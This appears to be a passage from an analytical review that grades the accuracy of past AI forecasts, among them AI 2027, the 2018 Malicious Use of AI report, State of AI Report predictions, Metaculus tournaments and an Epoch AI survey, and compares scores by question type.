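*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is more demanding because it contains dated numbers. It describes a fictional company whose systems automate AI research during 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue,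 at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, but admitted that some had been easy. One striking event came earlier than predicted. The scenario has an AI with formidable hacking skills in early 2027, but Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do months before then.

The numbers made the scenario easier to correct. The AI Futures Project used the 65% figure to calculate that, if the same pace continued, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Nobody can adjust the Belfer scenarios this way. However, Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of advanced AI are most useful as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners, for example, prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. By that standard, a scenario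 that never happens can still have been worth writing, and counting how often scenarios matched events does not measure their usefulness.

Threat analysts, unlike scenario writers, ask which attacks a technology makes cheaper or newly possible and who would want to carry them out. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) used this method in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 people from universities, companies and think tanks wrote after a workshop in Oxford. They considered only technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, so their claims can be judged as of February 2023. They were right that attacks with robots such as drones would outpace defences and that a strong ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near term. Two other claims were partly right. They expected attackers to use machine learning soon, but the cases known by the deadline were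 small, such as a 2019 fraud with a cloned voice, and the first spying campaign run mostly by AI came in 2025. They also expected growing limits on access to powerful AI, and OpenAI did keep GPT-3 on its own servers, but other developers gave their models away. They were wrong, on the public record, that attacks would become harder to trace, since investigators still named the culprits in most prominent cases. If partly correct claims count as half, they score 60% on these five claims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the 26, gave the horizon as five to ten years in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, and by that measure the claim about machine learning in attacks has already held.

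This result adds less to the Belfer record than it seems to, because Greg Allen was one of the 26. Another was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, the source of most of the public evidence of AI-run hacking. The forecast and its confirmation therefore depend partly on the same person, although Anthropic could not easily invent a Chinese spying campaign without others noticing.

### Question types

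| Question type | Claims | Held | Partly held | Failed | Not yet due | Not checkable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on society | 19 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 (42%) | 80% of 5 |
| Cost and spread | 16 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 (38%) | 79% of 7 |
| Technical capability | 31 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 (19%) | 78% of 18 |
| Behaviour of states | 27 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 (37%) | 73% of 13 |
| Timing of adoption | 19 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 (11%) | 39% of 9 |

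Timing of adoption stands out. It accounts for nine of the 52 settled claims and four of the six failures. If the failures had fallen at random, the chance that four or more of them would land among those nine claims is:

P = Σ C(9, k) × C(43, 6 − k) / C(52, 6), for k = 4, 5 and 6

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The probability is about 0.6% if the four failures are counted separately, which would make luck look like a poor explanation. But three of them are about self-driving cars, and two of those are borrowed forecasts that probably drew on the same optimism. Counting the three as one failure raises the probability to about 9%, which is only weak evidence against luck. If the claims not yet due turn out as now seems likely, timing would score 59% on 17 claims, which would narrow the gap but still leave timing last.

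The high score for effects on society is misleading because it comes from only five claims, and the two about jobs were safe predictions over a five-year period. Eight other claims, including the boldest, can't be checked. The forum post *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard, describes the same problem: the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard favours numbers over strategic claims that may matter more.

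The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives a larger sample. Every edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions graded from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses, which gives a score of 57% if partial hits count as half. This is well below the six sources' 70%, but each of the report's predictions has to name an event or threshold that a reader can check within about a year. The six sources' record on dated claims suggests that such predictions would score lower.

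A breakdown of 59 of these predictions by topic shows scores of 75% for industry, 67% for policy, 63% for research, and 38% each for geopolitics and investment. This is only weak evidence that companies and technology are easier to predict than governments. Industry and research together scored 67% on 26 predictions, while policy and geopolitics together scored 55% on ten, so one more correct prediction among those ten would nearly close the gap.

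In the six sources, claims about technical capability scored only slightly higher (78%) than claims about the behaviour of states (73%). More of the claims about states could not be checked, partly because governments' intentions are hidden and partly because authors wrote about risks. Easy claims, such as that pressure for tougher rules would grow, raised the score for states.

The State of AI Report also found that its misses had more to do with timing than with direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the dispute.

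### Whether forecasters were too early or too late

All four timing failures in the six sources put adoption too early. Forecasters elsewhere often made the opposite mistake about technical progress.

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many users' forecasts and weights them by past accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Despite prize money, the crowd's average log score was 0.70, only slightly better than the zero it would have earned by spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17.

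Prieto doubted that some of the other measures were informative about AI. For instance, the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that nobody uses to train AI. Questions about events roughly two years away were no harder to forecast than those less than a year away. This is some evidence that the length of the forecasts alone does not explain why the six sources' adoption claims failed, though few of Prieto's questions were about adoption.

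A 2022 tournament with 169 participants compared "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, with specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated how well language models would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. If proven forecasters and specialists do equally well, small differences in accuracy between a university panel and a commission are unsurprising.

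By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had become mostly accurate, at least among enthusiasts. Epoch AI described a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Their median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecast was too low for a hacking test (62%, against an actual 82%) and slightly too high for a coding test.

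Their forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculated that the forecast would still have been much too low with a corrected figure.

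The revenue figure is evidence against the rule that adoption always comes later than people expect. Adoption may instead come late when it requires new machines, safety approval or reorganisation, and early when customers can use a finished product through a website. The Pentagon's office staff showed both patterns, first missing RAND's deadline and then taking up GenAI.mil quickly. This explanation was devised after the events, so it needs testing on forecasts that nobody has graded yet.

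In 2017, Brundage overestimated technical progress every time he was wrong. Several of his forecasts had no upper limit, so those could only be wrong in that direction. The scorings suggest that people expected slightly too much of AI research in 2017 and far too little around 2022.

| Pattern | In the six sources | In outside scorings |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of adoption are hard to get right | Yes, though three of four failures concern cars | Yes (State of AI Report) |
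| Specific claims fail more often than loose ones | Yes | Yes (State of AI Report; *AI 2027*) |
| Forecasters underestimate technical progress | Weakly: one failure and a few claims that lean that way | Yes for 2019 to 2022; no for 2017, and mostly no for 2025 |
| Measured trends beat expert judgement | No | Yes, in one small sample (Brundage) |
| States are harder to predict than technology | Hardly | Weakly (State of AI Report) |
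| Some institutions forecast better than others | Only CRS stands out, on eight cautious claims | No direct test; specialists and superforecasters were about equal |
| Dated borrowed forecasts are unreliable | Yes, on three claims | Not tested |
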